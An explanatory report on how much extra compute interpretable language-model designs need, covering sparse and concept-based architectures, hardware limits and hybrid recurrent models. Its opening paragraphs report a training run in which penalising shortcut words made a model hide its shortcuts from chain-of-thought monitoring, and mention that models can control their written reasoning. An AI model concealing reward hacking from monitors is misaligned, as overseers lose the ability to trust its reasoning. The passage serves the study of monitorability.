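Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

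If the 26% rise reflects the true number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned shortcuts would have grown roughly fourfold, from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. Someone who watched only the vocabulary would have concluded that the model was improving. In a comparable run where training no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

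This is the problem Ought described in pipelines, because training on a measure of success changed what the messages meant. It can happen even when a developer is trying to avoid it. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises another leading company for the same mistake. Some models can also control what they write. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than any current model on a test of this ability, but nobody knew this when Google released the model because the test didn't exist yet.

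Developers may be able to restore some of the lost monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports that training models specifically to write informative reasoning made them easier to monitor, including models whose reasoning had already become less useful. It is still unclear whether the improvement would survive further training or a model's attempts to evade the monitor. Recent models can also do more without writing out their reasoning.

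Protecting written reasoning seems to be a much smaller burden on developers than training a readable design such as the ParityTransformer. But that burden could grow if a future architecture reasons more efficiently in activations than in words, because developers would then have to give up that efficiency in every new model to keep the reasoning readable.

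## How much extra compute does a readable model need?

Developers compare training methods by how much compute each needs to reach a given loss, and readable models can be compared with dense ones in the same way. The effective-compute penalty, k, is the compute a readable model needs to reach a dense model's loss, divided by the compute the dense model used. If a dense model reaches a loss of 2.8 with 10^19 arithmetic operations and a readable one needs 10^20, k is 10.

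The penalty may change as models grow. Every language model's loss has a floor, because even a perfect model couldn't always predict the next word. The rest of the loss is reducible, and it usually falls by a roughly constant proportion each time compute rises tenfold. If both kinds of model have the same floor, their losses at compute C are

dense: floor + aC^(−α)

readable: floor + bC^(−β)

The exponents α and β measure how fast each loss falls. Let C′ be the compute with which the readable model matches a dense model trained with C:

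1. The two reducible losses are equal, so b(C′)^(−β) = aC^(−α).
2. Solving for C′ gives C′ = (b/a)^(1/β) · C^(α/β).
3. Dividing by C gives k(C) = (b/a)^(1/β) · C^(α/β − 1).

The penalty k is constant only if the exponents α and β are equal. If we assume α is 0.060 for the dense model and β is 0.055 for the readable one, a penalty of 10 in a small experiment would grow to about 28 in a run with 100,000 times the compute. If the readable model's loss falls faster than the dense model's, k shrinks as compute grows.

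A readable design that permanently discards useful information would have a higher floor, and the formula would no longer apply. If its floor were 1.9 and the standard model's were 1.8, no amount of compute would bring the readable model's loss down to 1.85.

### What the multiples measure

| Design | Penalty | What people can read | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse transformer (Gao and colleagues) | 100 to 1,000 | Single connections in small circuits | Tens of millions of nonzero weights |
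| ParityTransformer (Mack and colleagues) | 8 to 14 | Features entering each layer's neurons | 1.3 billion parameters |
| Sparse Transformer (Korznikov and colleagues) | About 3 to 6, from layer sizes | Neurons active on each token | Five layers, children's stories |
| Concept module (Madsen and colleagues) | Reported as a small, fixed offset | Concepts' contributions to the final scores | 8 billion parameters, with no dense twin |

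The designs behind these multiples reveal different things. A concept module can't show a calculation connection by connection, however much compute it uses. Weight sparsity can, but a reader who only wants to know which topics influenced an answer has no reason to use a hundred times the compute. Designs that reveal more of the computation tend to need more compute, although four designs from different laboratories can't establish a rule. A modification that needs little extra compute, such as the tensor-based transformer variant, may also reveal very little so far.

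Most of the ParityTransformer's extra compute comes from needing more training tokens. The 1.3-billion-parameter version needed 20 billion tokens to reach a loss of 2.808, while a dense model of the same shape reached 2.828 with 3.0 billion, a ratio of 6.7. Each token also took 1.22 times as long to process on the same chips, so training took about 8 times as much compute in total.

Mack and colleagues give a range of 8 to 14 times the compute of a dense model at 1.3 billion parameters, but the upper figure matches the result for their 205-million-parameter model, which needed 9.4 times as many tokens and took 1.47 times as long per token. A version of the smaller model with a deeper hierarchy of features matched the dense model's loss more closely but took 2.06 times as long per token, which brought the total to about 19 times the compute.

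The choice of training lengths could explain why the penalty appears to fall as the model grows. A common rule of thumb is that training uses compute most efficiently at about 20 tokens per parameter. The small ParityTransformer was trained on nearly 100 tokens per parameter, so a larger model trained on less text would probably have reached the same loss with less compute. This inflates the small model's penalty. The large dense model was trained on only about two tokens per parameter, so it used more compute than necessary to reach its loss, which lowers the penalty measured at the larger size. A fair comparison would use the model of each kind that reaches the target loss with the least compute.

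Korznikov and colleagues gave the Sparse Transformer layers of neurons eight times as wide as those of a dense model with roughly the same loss, and trained both models on the same number of tokens. Including attention, each transformer layer has about 5.7 times as many weights as in the dense model. Skipping the output weights of inactive neurons would reduce the arithmetic to about three times the dense model's.

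The extra compute that weight-sparse models need is in a different range. Gao and colleagues expect better training methods and software to improve these models considerably, but doubt they will ever approach the efficiency of dense models.

All these penalties are relative to dense models, but most leading models are mixtures of experts. If a mixture could match a dense model with a third of the compute, a readable model that needed ten times the dense model's compute would need thirty times the mixture's, unless developers could make the readable model a mixture of experts too.

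### How small is Guide Labs' offset?

Madsen and colleagues make the most encouraging claim, that a concept module adds a small fixed overhead and "not a scaling tax". They trained next-token models and diffusion models, each with and without the module, at four compute budgets. For each of these four families, they trained four to six sizes of model at every budget and estimated the lowest loss achievable.

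They call the gap in loss small, but loss falls so slowly with compute that a small gap can be expensive to close. The loss of their ordinary next-token models was roughly proportional to C^(−0.060), in a fit without a floor. At that rate, the compute needed to make up a gap is:

| Gap in loss | Compute needed to close it |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2 times |
| 3% | 1.6 times |
| 5% | 2.3 times |
| 10% | 4.9 times |

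The individual losses appear only in plots, so the estimates here are rough. For diffusion models with the concept module, the fitted line gives a loss of about 3.63 at 10^20 operations. Judging by the axis ranges in the version that Madsen and colleagues published in June 2026, the best ordinary diffusion model with the same compute reached a loss between 3.25 and 3.45. A concept model would need about two to five times as much compute to match it. Among next-token models, the best concept model with 3.09 × 10^20 operations seems to have done no better than the best ordinary one with 10^20, so concept models of this type probably need at least three times as much compute.

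That is far less than the penalty for weight sparsity, but a developer would notice it. It could also be smaller in larger models, because the module takes up much less of their compute. According to the researchers' formula for operations per token, the module adds this much arithmetic:

| Size of the underlying transformer | Added arithmetic |
|---|---|
| 10 million parameters | 191% |
| 200 million | 31% |
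| 1.5 billion | 10% |
| 8 billion | About 3% |

But even at 200 million parameters, the module adds too little computation to explain a threefold increase in compute. The rest of the increase may come from the extra training objectives, which compete with predicting text.

The large overhead at small sizes also distorts the fits. It makes the smallest concept models unusually poor, so the loss appears to fall faster with compute than it does, a bias Madsen and colleagues acknowledge. Their exponent for next-token models is 0.060 without the module and 0.070 with it. If those were the true exponents, k would fall by 28% with every tenfold increase in compute. A k of 3 at 10^20 operations would fall to 1 at about 2 × 10^23, and beyond that readable models would need less compute to train than ordinary ones. The fits that include a floor give an equally implausible result, with a floor of 1.86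 for ordinary models and 1.19 for concept models. The uncertainty ranges of the two floors overlap, so the data are also compatible with a common floor.

Steerling-8B shows how much the bias can distort a forecast. The straight-line fit predicted a loss of 2.25, but the model reached 2.72, which the fit predicted would take only about one-fourteenth of the compute it used. The fit with a floor was much closer, at 2.61. But even that error of 0.11 is equivalent to a nearly twofold difference in compute, about the low end of the penalty estimated for diffusion models.

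More importantly, this forecast used small concept models to predict a large one. It couldn't measure the gap to an ordinary model, because Guide Labs did not train an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model on the same data. Other companies' models are a poor substitute, because they also differ in data and training methods. Madsen and colleagues estimate that Llama 2 and LLaDA each used about twice Steerling-8B's compute, yet the two models' average scores differ by almost 14 points.

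Training a matched model would not be very expensive. Pretraining Steerling-8B took about 161,000 GPU-hours, or roughly $320,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. The experiment would be unusually informative for a funder deciding whether to support concept models.

The modest compute penalty also depends on keeping the residual, which lets unexplained information reach the output instead of being discarded. In December 2025, Ismail and colleagues reported nearly overlapping benchmark curves for models with and without a strict bottleneck, at three sizes. The company's later test without the residual instead found a loss in capability, and Madsen and colleagues did not know how that loss would change with scale.

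### Extrapolating to the frontier

The small runs used for the fits cover less than two orders of magnitude of compute, though Guide Labs describes its experiments as covering three. The ordinary and concept models share only two compute budgets, 10^19 and 3 × 10^19 operations. The ParityTransformer's largest run took about 1.6 × 10^20, and Steerling-8B took 7.6 × 10^22.

Leading developers rarely publish their training compute, so this section assumes a round figure of 10^27 operations for a frontier run. That is about 13,000 times Steerling-8B's compute, 6 million times the largest ParityTransformer's, and 33 million times the highest compute level at which Guide Labs trained both kinds of model.

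Small errors in the exponents matter when extrapolating this far. The exponent for ordinary next-token models is uncertain by about ±0.002. If the true exponents were 0.062 for ordinary models and 0.058 for readable ones, the compute penalty would grow about 3.3-fold from 3 × 10^19 to 10^27 operations, so a threefold penalty would become tenfold. If the exponents were swapped, the threefold penalty would nearly disappear. Experiments this small couldn't distinguish between these outcomes even if the concept models' fits were unbiased.

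A few larger pairs of models would help more than many small ones. Training one readable and one ordinary model with 10^22 operations each would reduce the extrapolation from about seven and a half orders of magnitude to five. At that size, the concept module's own arithmetic would also matter little.

### From compute to years

A penalty can also be expressed as a delay. Developers keep finding ways to reach the same loss with less compute, so a readable model that is too expensive today may be affordable later. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, the delay is

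years = log k / log g

At an assumed threefold yearly gain, a penalty of 10 is a delay of about 2.1 years, and a penalty of 1,000 is about 6.3 years. The current rate at leading companies may be quite different, so it is worth seeing how much the answer depends on it:

| Penalty | Twofold gain a year | Threefold | Tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 years | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 3.3 years | 2.1 | 1.0 |
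| 100 | 6.6 years | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 years | 6.3 | 3.0 |

Faster progress shortens the delay but doesn't make the readable model more competitive. At a penalty of 10, the readable model can always do only what a dense model could do with a tenth of the compute. A hospital that needs only a fixed level of ability can wait for the readable model to reach it, but a company competing to sell the most capable model can't wait, because its rivals' dense models improve in the meantime.

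The conversion also assumes that every improvement helps both kinds of model equally. Most researchers work on ordinary architectures, and some of their methods may not work on readable models. If dense models became three times as efficient each year and readable models twice as efficient, the compute penalty would grow by half every year and be nearly eight times as large after five years. Even a readable design that starts close to dense performance could fall far behind without enough research on readable models.

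### Serving costs and useful work

Developers train a model once but may run it for millions of users, so the compute needed to run it can matter more than k. For weight-sparse models, Gao and colleagues give the same multiples for training and running. Most of the ParityTransformer's extra compute goes to longer training.

For example, suppose that training a dense model takes 1 unit of compute and running it over its lifetime takes 3, for a total of 4. A weight-sparse model that needed a hundred times as much compute for both would use 400. A ParityTransformer with the larger version's ratios would take about 8.1 units to train. If it ran slower by the same factor of 1.22 as in training, running it would take about 3.7. The total would be 11.8, or about three times the dense model's total, compared with about eight times for training alone. The ratio would be lower for a more heavily used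 model.

The compute a concept model uses for each answer depends on how the developer makes up the lost performance. It rises if the developer makes the model larger, but not if they train the same model on more text.

Two models with the same loss may not be equally useful. The larger ParityTransformer did slightly better than its dense counterpart on both accuracy tests, scoring 38.5% against 37.0% on HellaSwag and 31.1% against 29.3% on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage. But a version with extra training objectives meant to make its features clearer scored only 26.4% on LAMBADA, even though its loss was just 1.2% higher than the first version's. Steerling-8B's developers were surprised to see its MMLU score fall late in pretraining while its validation loss stayed roughly level.

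Loss is an even weaker guide to how well a model performs as an agent, because small differences in reliability compound over hundreds of steps. None of these readable models is capable enough for researchers to measure that effect. Even after further training on code, Steerling-8B solved only 8.5% of the problems in HumanEval, a test of short programming exercises. Leading models in 2026, by comparison, often complete software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more.

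## Do chips and software shut out sparse and modular networks?

Some of the extra compute that readable models need may be due to the hardware they run on. *The Hardware Lottery* (Sara Hooker, 2020) uses its title phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. If sparse networks lost only for this reason, new chips or code could make them competitive.

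Neural networks are the main example in Sara Hooker's "The Hardware Lottery". Researchers had most of the algorithms by the late 1980s, but the processors of the time were bad at multiplying large matrices. Networks with many layers became practical only after people repurposed graphics chips (GPUs) in the 2000s. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats. A year later, researchers did the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

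Hooker expected specialised chips to make unusual ideas even more expensive to try. Capsule networks, an image-recognition design, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about accelerators built around transformers. But six years ago Hooker thought the next few generations of chips, or specialised code, would probably remove the bias against sparse networks with scattered zeros.

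### Why a hundredfold saving disappears

A GPU multiplies matrices in blocks called tiles. It copies a tile of weights and a tile of activations from main memory into a small, fast memory beside the arithmetic units, multiplies them, and moves on to the next pair. Copying a number often takes longer than doing arithmetic on it, so the GPU is fast only if it uses each copied number many times.

Suppose the tiles are 128 by 128, and only 1% of the weights are nonzero, scattered at random:

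| | Dense tile | 1% of weights nonzero |
|---|---|---|
| Weights copied | 16,384 | 164, plus their 164 positions |
| Activations copied | 16,384 | About 11,900 |
| Multiplications | 2,097,152 | About 21,000 |
| Multiplications per number copied | 64 | 1.7 |

The sparse tile needs 1% of the multiplications but 37% of the copying. The GPU still has to copy most of the activations, because it can skip one only if all 128 weights that multiply it are zero. It can almost never skip a whole tile, since the chance that all 16,384 weights are zero is less than one in 10^71. Even with blocks of 16 by 16, only about 8% would be empty.

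The remaining multiplications also run on a slower part of the chip. Gao and colleagues explain that NVIDIA's H100 GPU can do about 989 trillion operations a second on its tensor cores, which multiply whole tiles, but only about 60 trillion on its other units. Scattered weights usually have to use the slower units. Even if copying took no time, the 1% matrix would run about 6 times faster than the dense one rather than 100 times. In practice, the slower units beat the tensor cores only when fewer than 1% of the weights were nonzero, so at 1% there is roughly no gain.

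Sparse networks can run much more slowly than ordinary ones on standard software. Xia, Lion and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Structured Sparsity for Large Models*, timed a layer that combined 5% scattered weights with a compact dense part. It took less than half the memory of an ordinary layer but ran 37 times slower. They used an older GPU and the sparse routines built into PyTorch, a popular machine learning toolkit. *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025), a survey, finds that several major frameworks still have limited support for scattered zeros.

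Better code helps sparse networks run faster. *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a program for the H100 that is on average almost four times as fast as an earlier sparse program. But that test used matrices with half their weights at zero, which is not nearly sparse enough for anyone to interpret the network.

### Zeros in a regular pattern

NVIDIA's GPUs have supported one regular pattern, called 2:4 sparsity, since 2020. At least two of every four neighbouring weights must be zero. The chip stores the other two with their positions and can multiply up to twice as fast.

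In *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?*, Qin (2026) measured speed-ups of 1.3 to 1.7 times on the main matrix multiplications. A complete model, retrained on 13 billion tokens to recover from the 2:4 sparsity, processed prompts 27% faster on an H100. Without retraining, 2:4 sparsity cut the score on school maths problems from 55% to 3%.

In 2026 two widely used open-source packages, vLLM and LLM Compressor, removed support for 2:4 sparsity because few people used it. Qin's explanation is that developers can save memory and time with less damage by storing every weight with fewer bits. Keeping two of four 8-bit weights takes 20 bits, including two bits to record each position, and the same space can hold all four weights at 5 bits each. On random data drawn from a bell curve, the first method has an error of 36.4% and the second 5.5%. This kind of sparsity therefore lost on merit despite having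 its own hardware for six years, at least as a way to save memory and time.

2:4 sparsity, which keeps two of every four weights, wouldn't make networks readable. A neuron with 2,048 inputs would keep 1,024 of them, while one in OpenAI's sparsest models keeps only a handful. *SlideSparse* adapts the 2:4 hardware to patterns such as six nonzero weights in every eight, which do less harm to accuracy but are even further from readable.

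*Compression Trinity* (2026) describes another difficulty, which arises in training. The hardware needs the zeros to follow the pattern in the direction it reads the matrix. But training also uses the matrix with its rows and columns swapped, and four neighbours in a column may all be nonzero even when every row follows the pattern.

The sparsity pattern that chips support can also change. For 4-bit numbers, NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs require the zeros to come in adjacent pairs. When Qin took a model retrained for the old pattern and converted it to the new one, the conversion discarded a third of the trained weights and ruined the model. A developer who designs a network around one chip's sparsity pattern may have to start again for the next chip.

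Block sparsity is more flexible. The zeros fill whole square blocks, which the GPU can skip. With 5% of the weights nonzero, Xia and colleagues ran a layer 1.49 times as fast as a dense one when the blocks were 16 by 16, and 2.33 times as fast when they were 64 by 64. They had to write their own code because PyTorch's block-sparse routine was slower than dense multiplication at every size. The model also has to be trained with the blocks in place. Forcing 16-by-16 blocks on a model trained with scattered zeros raised its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 14 to about 1,500.

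Block sparsity recovers speed by restoring many of the connections that weight sparsity was supposed to remove, which makes the network harder to interpret. A single 16-by-16 block contains 256 connections, while the whole circuit for closing a string has nine.

### Skipping inactive neurons

Activation sparsity avoids some of these problems because the GPU can skip an entire row or column of weights when a neuron is inactive. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, wrote new GPU code for models in which more than 99% of neurons are inactive on an average token. With this code, the models ran up to 20.5% faster and trained up to 21.9% faster.

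These gains are small for so many zeros, partly because the GPU has to do about a third of the arithmetic in each layer of neurons to find out which ones are active. But if those layers account for 80% of a model's arithmetic, as they can in large models, skipping the rest of their arithmetic should still more than double the model's speed. The number of active neurons also varies enormously between tokens, so the code has to allow for rare tokens that activate far more than the average. The Sparse Transformer always activates eight neurons per layer, so it should be easier to speed up.

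### What a perfect chip would leave

Chip designers could abandon tiles. Cerebras, for example, builds a processor from a whole silicon wafer. The processor has memory beside each core and can skip multiplications by zero.

Gao and colleagues argue that no chip will ever handle scattered weights as efficiently as dense ones. Moving weights one at a time requires wiring that can take any weight to any arithmetic unit, and that wiring takes up space a dense chip would use for arithmetic. This limit is physical, but the argument doesn't establish how large the loss has to be. If a sparse chip could do only a tenth as many multiplications per second as a dense one, it would still be 100 times faster than a dense chip that multiplied all the zeros in a layer where one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

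The larger obstacle to training sparse networks is the training method. Each training step involves three large matrix multiplications per layer. The first computes the layer's output, and the second passes the error back to earlier layers. The third multiplies two dense matrices to compute an update for every weight, so a chip that skips zero weights can't speed it up.

The gradual start costs compute too. If the share of nonzero weights falls steadily from 100% to almost nothing over the first half of training, it averages about 25% over the whole run. Counting only these three multiplications, a chip that skipped every zero weight perfectly would still have to do this fraction of the original arithmetic:

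1/3 + (2/3 × 0.25) = 1/2

So a perfect chip would only halve the compute for training, unless the method changed as well. Gao and colleagues think it can. In some experiments they removed most of the weights within the first few steps and got a similar final loss, and they suggest updating the selection of weights less often or making it less exact. They also found that a slow PyTorch routine for picking the largest values took up much of the training time, and that a simple replacement was much faster. The optimiser was harder to slim down because it stores running averages for every weight, including the zeros, and discarding most of these averages made training noticeably worse.

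| Source of extra compute | Cause | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered weights don't fit in tiles | Present GPUs, and partly physics | A different chip, with some loss remaining |
| Updates for weights that stay zero | Training method | Choose the weights less often |
| Dense start | Training method | Remove weights sooner |
| Slow selection of the largest values | Code | Faster routines, which already exist |
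| Too few connections to predict as well | The sparsity itself | None from hardware |

Better hardware could help much more with running a model than with training it, because a finished model needs no updates. If the speedup from sparse multiplication on an H100 keeps growing in proportion as the share of nonzero weights falls below the 1% break-even point, a model with 0.1% of its weights nonzero would run about ten times faster than with dense multiplication. That would cut a 100- to 1,000-fold penalty to 10- to 100-fold without a new chip. This rough estimate suggests that present chips and code cause a large part of the weight-sparse penalty. In principle they could cause nearly all of it, since 99.9% of such a model's dense multiplications involve zeros. Gao and colleagues don't separate the effect of wasted arithmetic from that of the sparsity constraint itself, so it is unknown how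 much of the penalty would remain on ideal hardware.

### Two designs that fit the chip

Mixture of experts became popular partly because its form of sparsity suits GPUs. Each expert is an ordinary dense matrix, which the tensor cores multiply at full speed, and the GPU skips the unused experts.

Even mixtures of experts can become too sparse for the hardware. A GPU has to load an expert's weights from main memory before using them, which is efficient only if many tokens share the expert. In *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) used many mixtures of experts to fit a formula that predicts loss. For a fixed amount of arithmetic, the predicted loss kept falling as the models became sparser, up to the highest sparsity they covered, where each token used only 1.5% of the parameters. But on four machines of NVIDIA B200 GPUs, the sparsest models couldn't complete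 that much arithmetic in the five days allowed. Once they accounted for memory and communication, a less sparse model had the lowest predicted loss.

This affects readability, because experts tend to become more specialised as their number grows. Rare features are the most wasteful to load, and Mack and colleagues expect an interpretable model to need many of them, some of which might appear only once in a batch of text.

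Their ParityTransformer avoids this loading by calculating each feature's direction on the chip. The search for active features also suits the hardware. Each "child" feature has its parent's direction with a fixed pattern of signs flipped, and the patterns are the same for every parent, so the GPU can score all the children with one ordinary dense multiplication.

A version that stores its directions and searches all of them takes 3.15 times as long per token as a dense model, while the 1.3-billion-parameter ParityTransformer takes 1.22 times as long. With a deeper hierarchy, the stored version would have 14.2 billion parameters, and it ran out of memory in the researchers' standard set-up.

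Better chips could therefore do little more for the ParityTransformer. Removing the whole slowdown would reduce its training penalty only from about 8 to 6.7, because the rest comes from needing more text. Some of that extra text might be needed because the design was fitted to the chip, if a model could train faster when its directions were learned rather than fixed. Steerling-8B's concept module also relies mainly on dense matrices, so a chip designed to handle scattered zeros would hardly help it.

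The hardware lottery thus explains much more about weight sparsity than about the readable designs trained at larger sizes. Hooker's prediction has not come true for scattered weights on mainstream GPUs, but the designs closest to dense models in cost don't need it to.

### Would AI-written code make switching cheaper?

Programming is part of the obstacle. Gao and colleagues tried some changes that would have allowed faster sparse code, but many required rebuilding their software in ways that slowed down experiments, so they prioritised research over faster code. Hooker warned that fast code would need increasingly specialised skills as chips diversified. AI systems that write and test GPU code could provide those skills cheaply. Claude Opus 4.6 has already helped with one hardware-friendly design, the ParityTransformer, by suggesting the mathematical construction behind its directions.

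Developers would also use the same AI to speed up dense models. Sparse models probably have more to gain, because experts have already spent years optimising dense multiplication, and the block-sparse results show how much one new program can help. But new programs can't add arithmetic units for scattered weights to an H100, or reduce the amount of text a ParityTransformer needs.

New chips are a bigger commitment than new software. Hooker estimated that developing one costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years, and noted that chip makers need a use that will last more than three years. A single grant could pay for sparse code that anyone could keep using, but a sparse chip would need enough customers to fund its successors, or dense chips would soon overtake it.

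## What happened to architectures that nearly matched the transformer?

Since 2023, several developers have built language models that replace most or all of a transformer's attention with a more efficient way of retaining information from earlier text. These models run on ordinary GPUs, and some predict text about as well as transformers do. Their history roughly shows how large an advantage a rival needs before developers will switch.

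### Looking back or keeping a summary

In a transformer, each attention head compares every token with all the tokens before it. A text of 1,000 tokens takes about 500,000 comparisons per head and a text of 2,000 takes about 2 million, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. The model also has to store a key and a value for every earlier token in memory known as the KV cache.

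A recurrent layer keeps a fixed-size summary and updates it after each token. State-space models such as Mamba and linear-attention models such as Gated DeltaNet work this way. The simplest linear-attention layer multiplies each token's key by its value and adds the result to the summary. It retrieves information by multiplying the summary by a query.

Suppose each key is a pair of numbers and each value is a single number. Token A has the key (1, 0) and the value 5, and token B has the key (0, 1) and the value 2. These keys are at right angles, so the layer can recover both values exactly. Then token C arrives with the key (0.6, 0.8) and the value 10:

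| Stored so far | Summary | Lookup of A (should be 5) | Lookup of B (should be 2) | Lookup of C (should be 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | (5, 2) | 5 | 2 | |
| A, B and C, by simple addition | (11, 10) | 11 | 10 | 14.6 |
| A, B and C, by the delta rule | (8.24, 6.32) | 8.2 | 6.3 | 10 |

Gated DeltaNet uses the delta rule, which first looks up C's key and gets 4.6, then writes only the missing 5.4. The newest value is now correct, but the older ones are still wrong. Gated DeltaNet also has a gate that lets old content fade.

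Real layers have more room, but they still fill up. Each recurrent head in Kimi K3 keeps 16,384 running sums, and after 128 tokens some keys have to overlap (codepointer, *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*). In return, the layers use very little memory. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Olmo Hybrid* that for a text of 32,000 tokens, an ordinary attention layer in a 7-billion-parameter model stores 512 megabytes, while a Gated DeltaNet layer stores about one megabyte.

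Purely recurrent models do badly at finding a particular item in a long text. On RULER, a test of this ability, Falcon Mamba scored 68% at 4,000 tokens and 5% at 32,000.

The size of the summary is only one cause. In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) gave two Mamba-2 models an invented phone book and named the person to look up before listing the entries, so the models had to remember only one number. The models still did worse as the phone book got longer. Marking the right entry with the word "target" more than doubled one model's accuracy on long phone books.

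Mamba's gates control how much of each token enters the summary. Yarden and colleagues found that the models took nearly ten layers to clearly represent that an entry matched the requested name, and the gates took several more layers to respond. By then, the layers that should have stored the number had often already run. When they turned up the gates on the right digits by hand, accuracy became nearly perfect, so better training or design might fix part of the problem.

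Another part may be harder to fix. *A Comparative Analysis of Attention Versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz, 2026) proved that, in a simplified prediction problem, state-space models need exponentially more width than attention to find an earlier item by its content. But the state-space models were better at accumulating evidence over time and needed less memory to combine items by position. These complementary strengths are a good reason to put both kinds of layer in one model.

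### From Mamba to Kimi K3

Mamba appeared in December 2023 and attracted a great deal of interest. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo Hybrid, writes in Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* that the early models faded because they were hard to implement and train and "fell over a bit when scaled up".

Small experiments by Merrill and colleagues show how that can happen. The scores below measure prediction error on a set of benchmarks, so lower is better. The hybrid has three Gated DeltaNet layers for each attention layer.

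| Architecture | 60 million parameters | 190 million | 370 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1.155 | 0.950 | 0.839 | 0.682 |
| Mamba-2 only | 1.146 | 0.941 | 0.843 | 0.718 |
| Gated DeltaNet only | 1.080 | 0.895 | 0.795 | 0.677 |
| Hybrid | 1.077 | 0.891 | 0.799 | 0.669 |

Mamba-2 was slightly ahead of the transformer at 190 million parameters but 5% behind at 1 billion. Someone who had tested only the smaller models would have expected the two to perform about equally at the larger size. The small experiments on concept models could be misleading in the same way.

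Gated DeltaNet held up better, even without attention. But the large developers that adopted it kept some attention layers so that their models could still look up individual tokens:

| Model | Recurrent layers | Attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next (2025) | 36 | 12 |
| Kimi Linear (October 2025) | 20 | 7 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 40 | 8 |
| Qwen3.5 397B (February 2026) | 45 | 15 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 69 | 24 |

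Nemotron uses Mamba-2, Qwen uses Gated DeltaNet, and the Kimi models use Kimi Delta Attention, a refinement of Gated DeltaNet that lets different parts of the summary fade at different rates. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) finds that in seven hybrids from 2026, the median share of attention layers was one in four.

Qwen's developers and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, both tested the design on a mid-sized model first. Qwen3-Next began as an alternative to Qwen's full-attention models, and Qwen3.5 then brought its design into the main line (Raschka, 2026, *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*). Moonshot tested the design in Kimi Linear, a model with 48 billion parameters. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Kimi Linear* that it beat a full-attention model trained with the same recipe, used up to 75% less KV cache, and generated text up to six times as fast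 with a million tokens of context. The memory saving is about what one would expect, since 20 of the model's 27 layers are recurrent.

Nine months later, Moonshot AI scaled the design up to 2.8 trillion parameters. *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the new model's scaling efficiency is about 2.5 times that of its predecessor, Kimi K2. That figure includes the effects of the recurrent layers and many other changes, such as a sparser mixture of experts and better data. At its release, K3 still trailed the best closed models.

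The successor, K3.1 Pro, came out in November 2026 and went further in the same direction. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, it keeps all 69 recurrent layers and gives the other 24 a form of sparse attention, which selects up to 2,048 earlier tokens instead of using all of them. Other companies have adopted Kimi Delta Attention. Yandex, for example, combines it with full attention in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026).

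### Developers that went back

MiniMax, a Chinese developer, built a large hybrid early but returned to full attention for its M2 model in October 2025. According to MiniMax (2025), its hybrid looked as good as full attention on the standard benchmarks of the time, but at a larger scale it was clearly worse at multi-step reasoning. The company devised a test for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention, but couldn't tell whether the test would still predict real performance in an even larger model.

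MiniMax also found the software immature. In theory, linear attention needs less computation than full attention after a few thousand tokens, but achieving this in a commercial service required solving several problems. One was prefix caching, in which a server reuses its work when many requests begin with the same text. With full attention, the server can reuse the stored tokens up to the point where two texts diverge. Linear attention mixes the tokens into a recurrent summary, so the server can reuse its work only if it saved a copy of the summary at or before that point.

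MiniMax has since looked for savings elsewhere. In May 2026 VentureBeat reported that its next series, M3, would use sparse attention.

Switching an existing model to a new architecture is also difficult. MiniMax tried to convert a partly trained model so that some of its attention covered only recent tokens, and performance on long texts fell noticeably. The company found that the roles of attention heads formed early in training and hardly changed afterwards. If this is generally true, developers can change architecture successfully only by training a new model from the start.

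IBM also returned to transformers. *IBM Granite 4.0*, by Soule and Bergmann, promoted a hybrid of Mamba and attention that needed much less memory and ran on cheaper GPUs. VentureBeat reported that IBM also released a small transformer-only version for platforms that weren't yet optimised for Mamba. But IBM's next language models, described in IBM Research's *Introducing the IBM Granite 4.1 family of models*, were dense transformers. The version with 8 billion parameters matched or beat the earlier hybrid with 32 billion, of which 9 billion were active on each token. This suggests that the hybrid's savings weren't large enough to keep IBM from preferring a simpler design, but it doesn't show that attention is better, because newer training methods could explain the result.

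### Olmo Hybrid

Ai2, the laboratory that developed FlexOlmo, ran the most informative comparison. Its Olmo 3 transformer has 7 billion parameters, and three-quarters of its attention layers cover only the latest 4,096 tokens. Merrill and colleagues replaced those layers with Gated DeltaNet, kept almost everything else the same, and trained the new model on about 6 trillion tokens.

Olmo Hybrid reached the same loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens and the same MMLU score with 49% fewer. Lambert calls this a gain of about two times, which fits the MMLU result, but the gain is closer to 1.5 times when measured by loss. That corresponds to an effective-compute penalty of about 0.65, where a value below 1 means the model saves compute.

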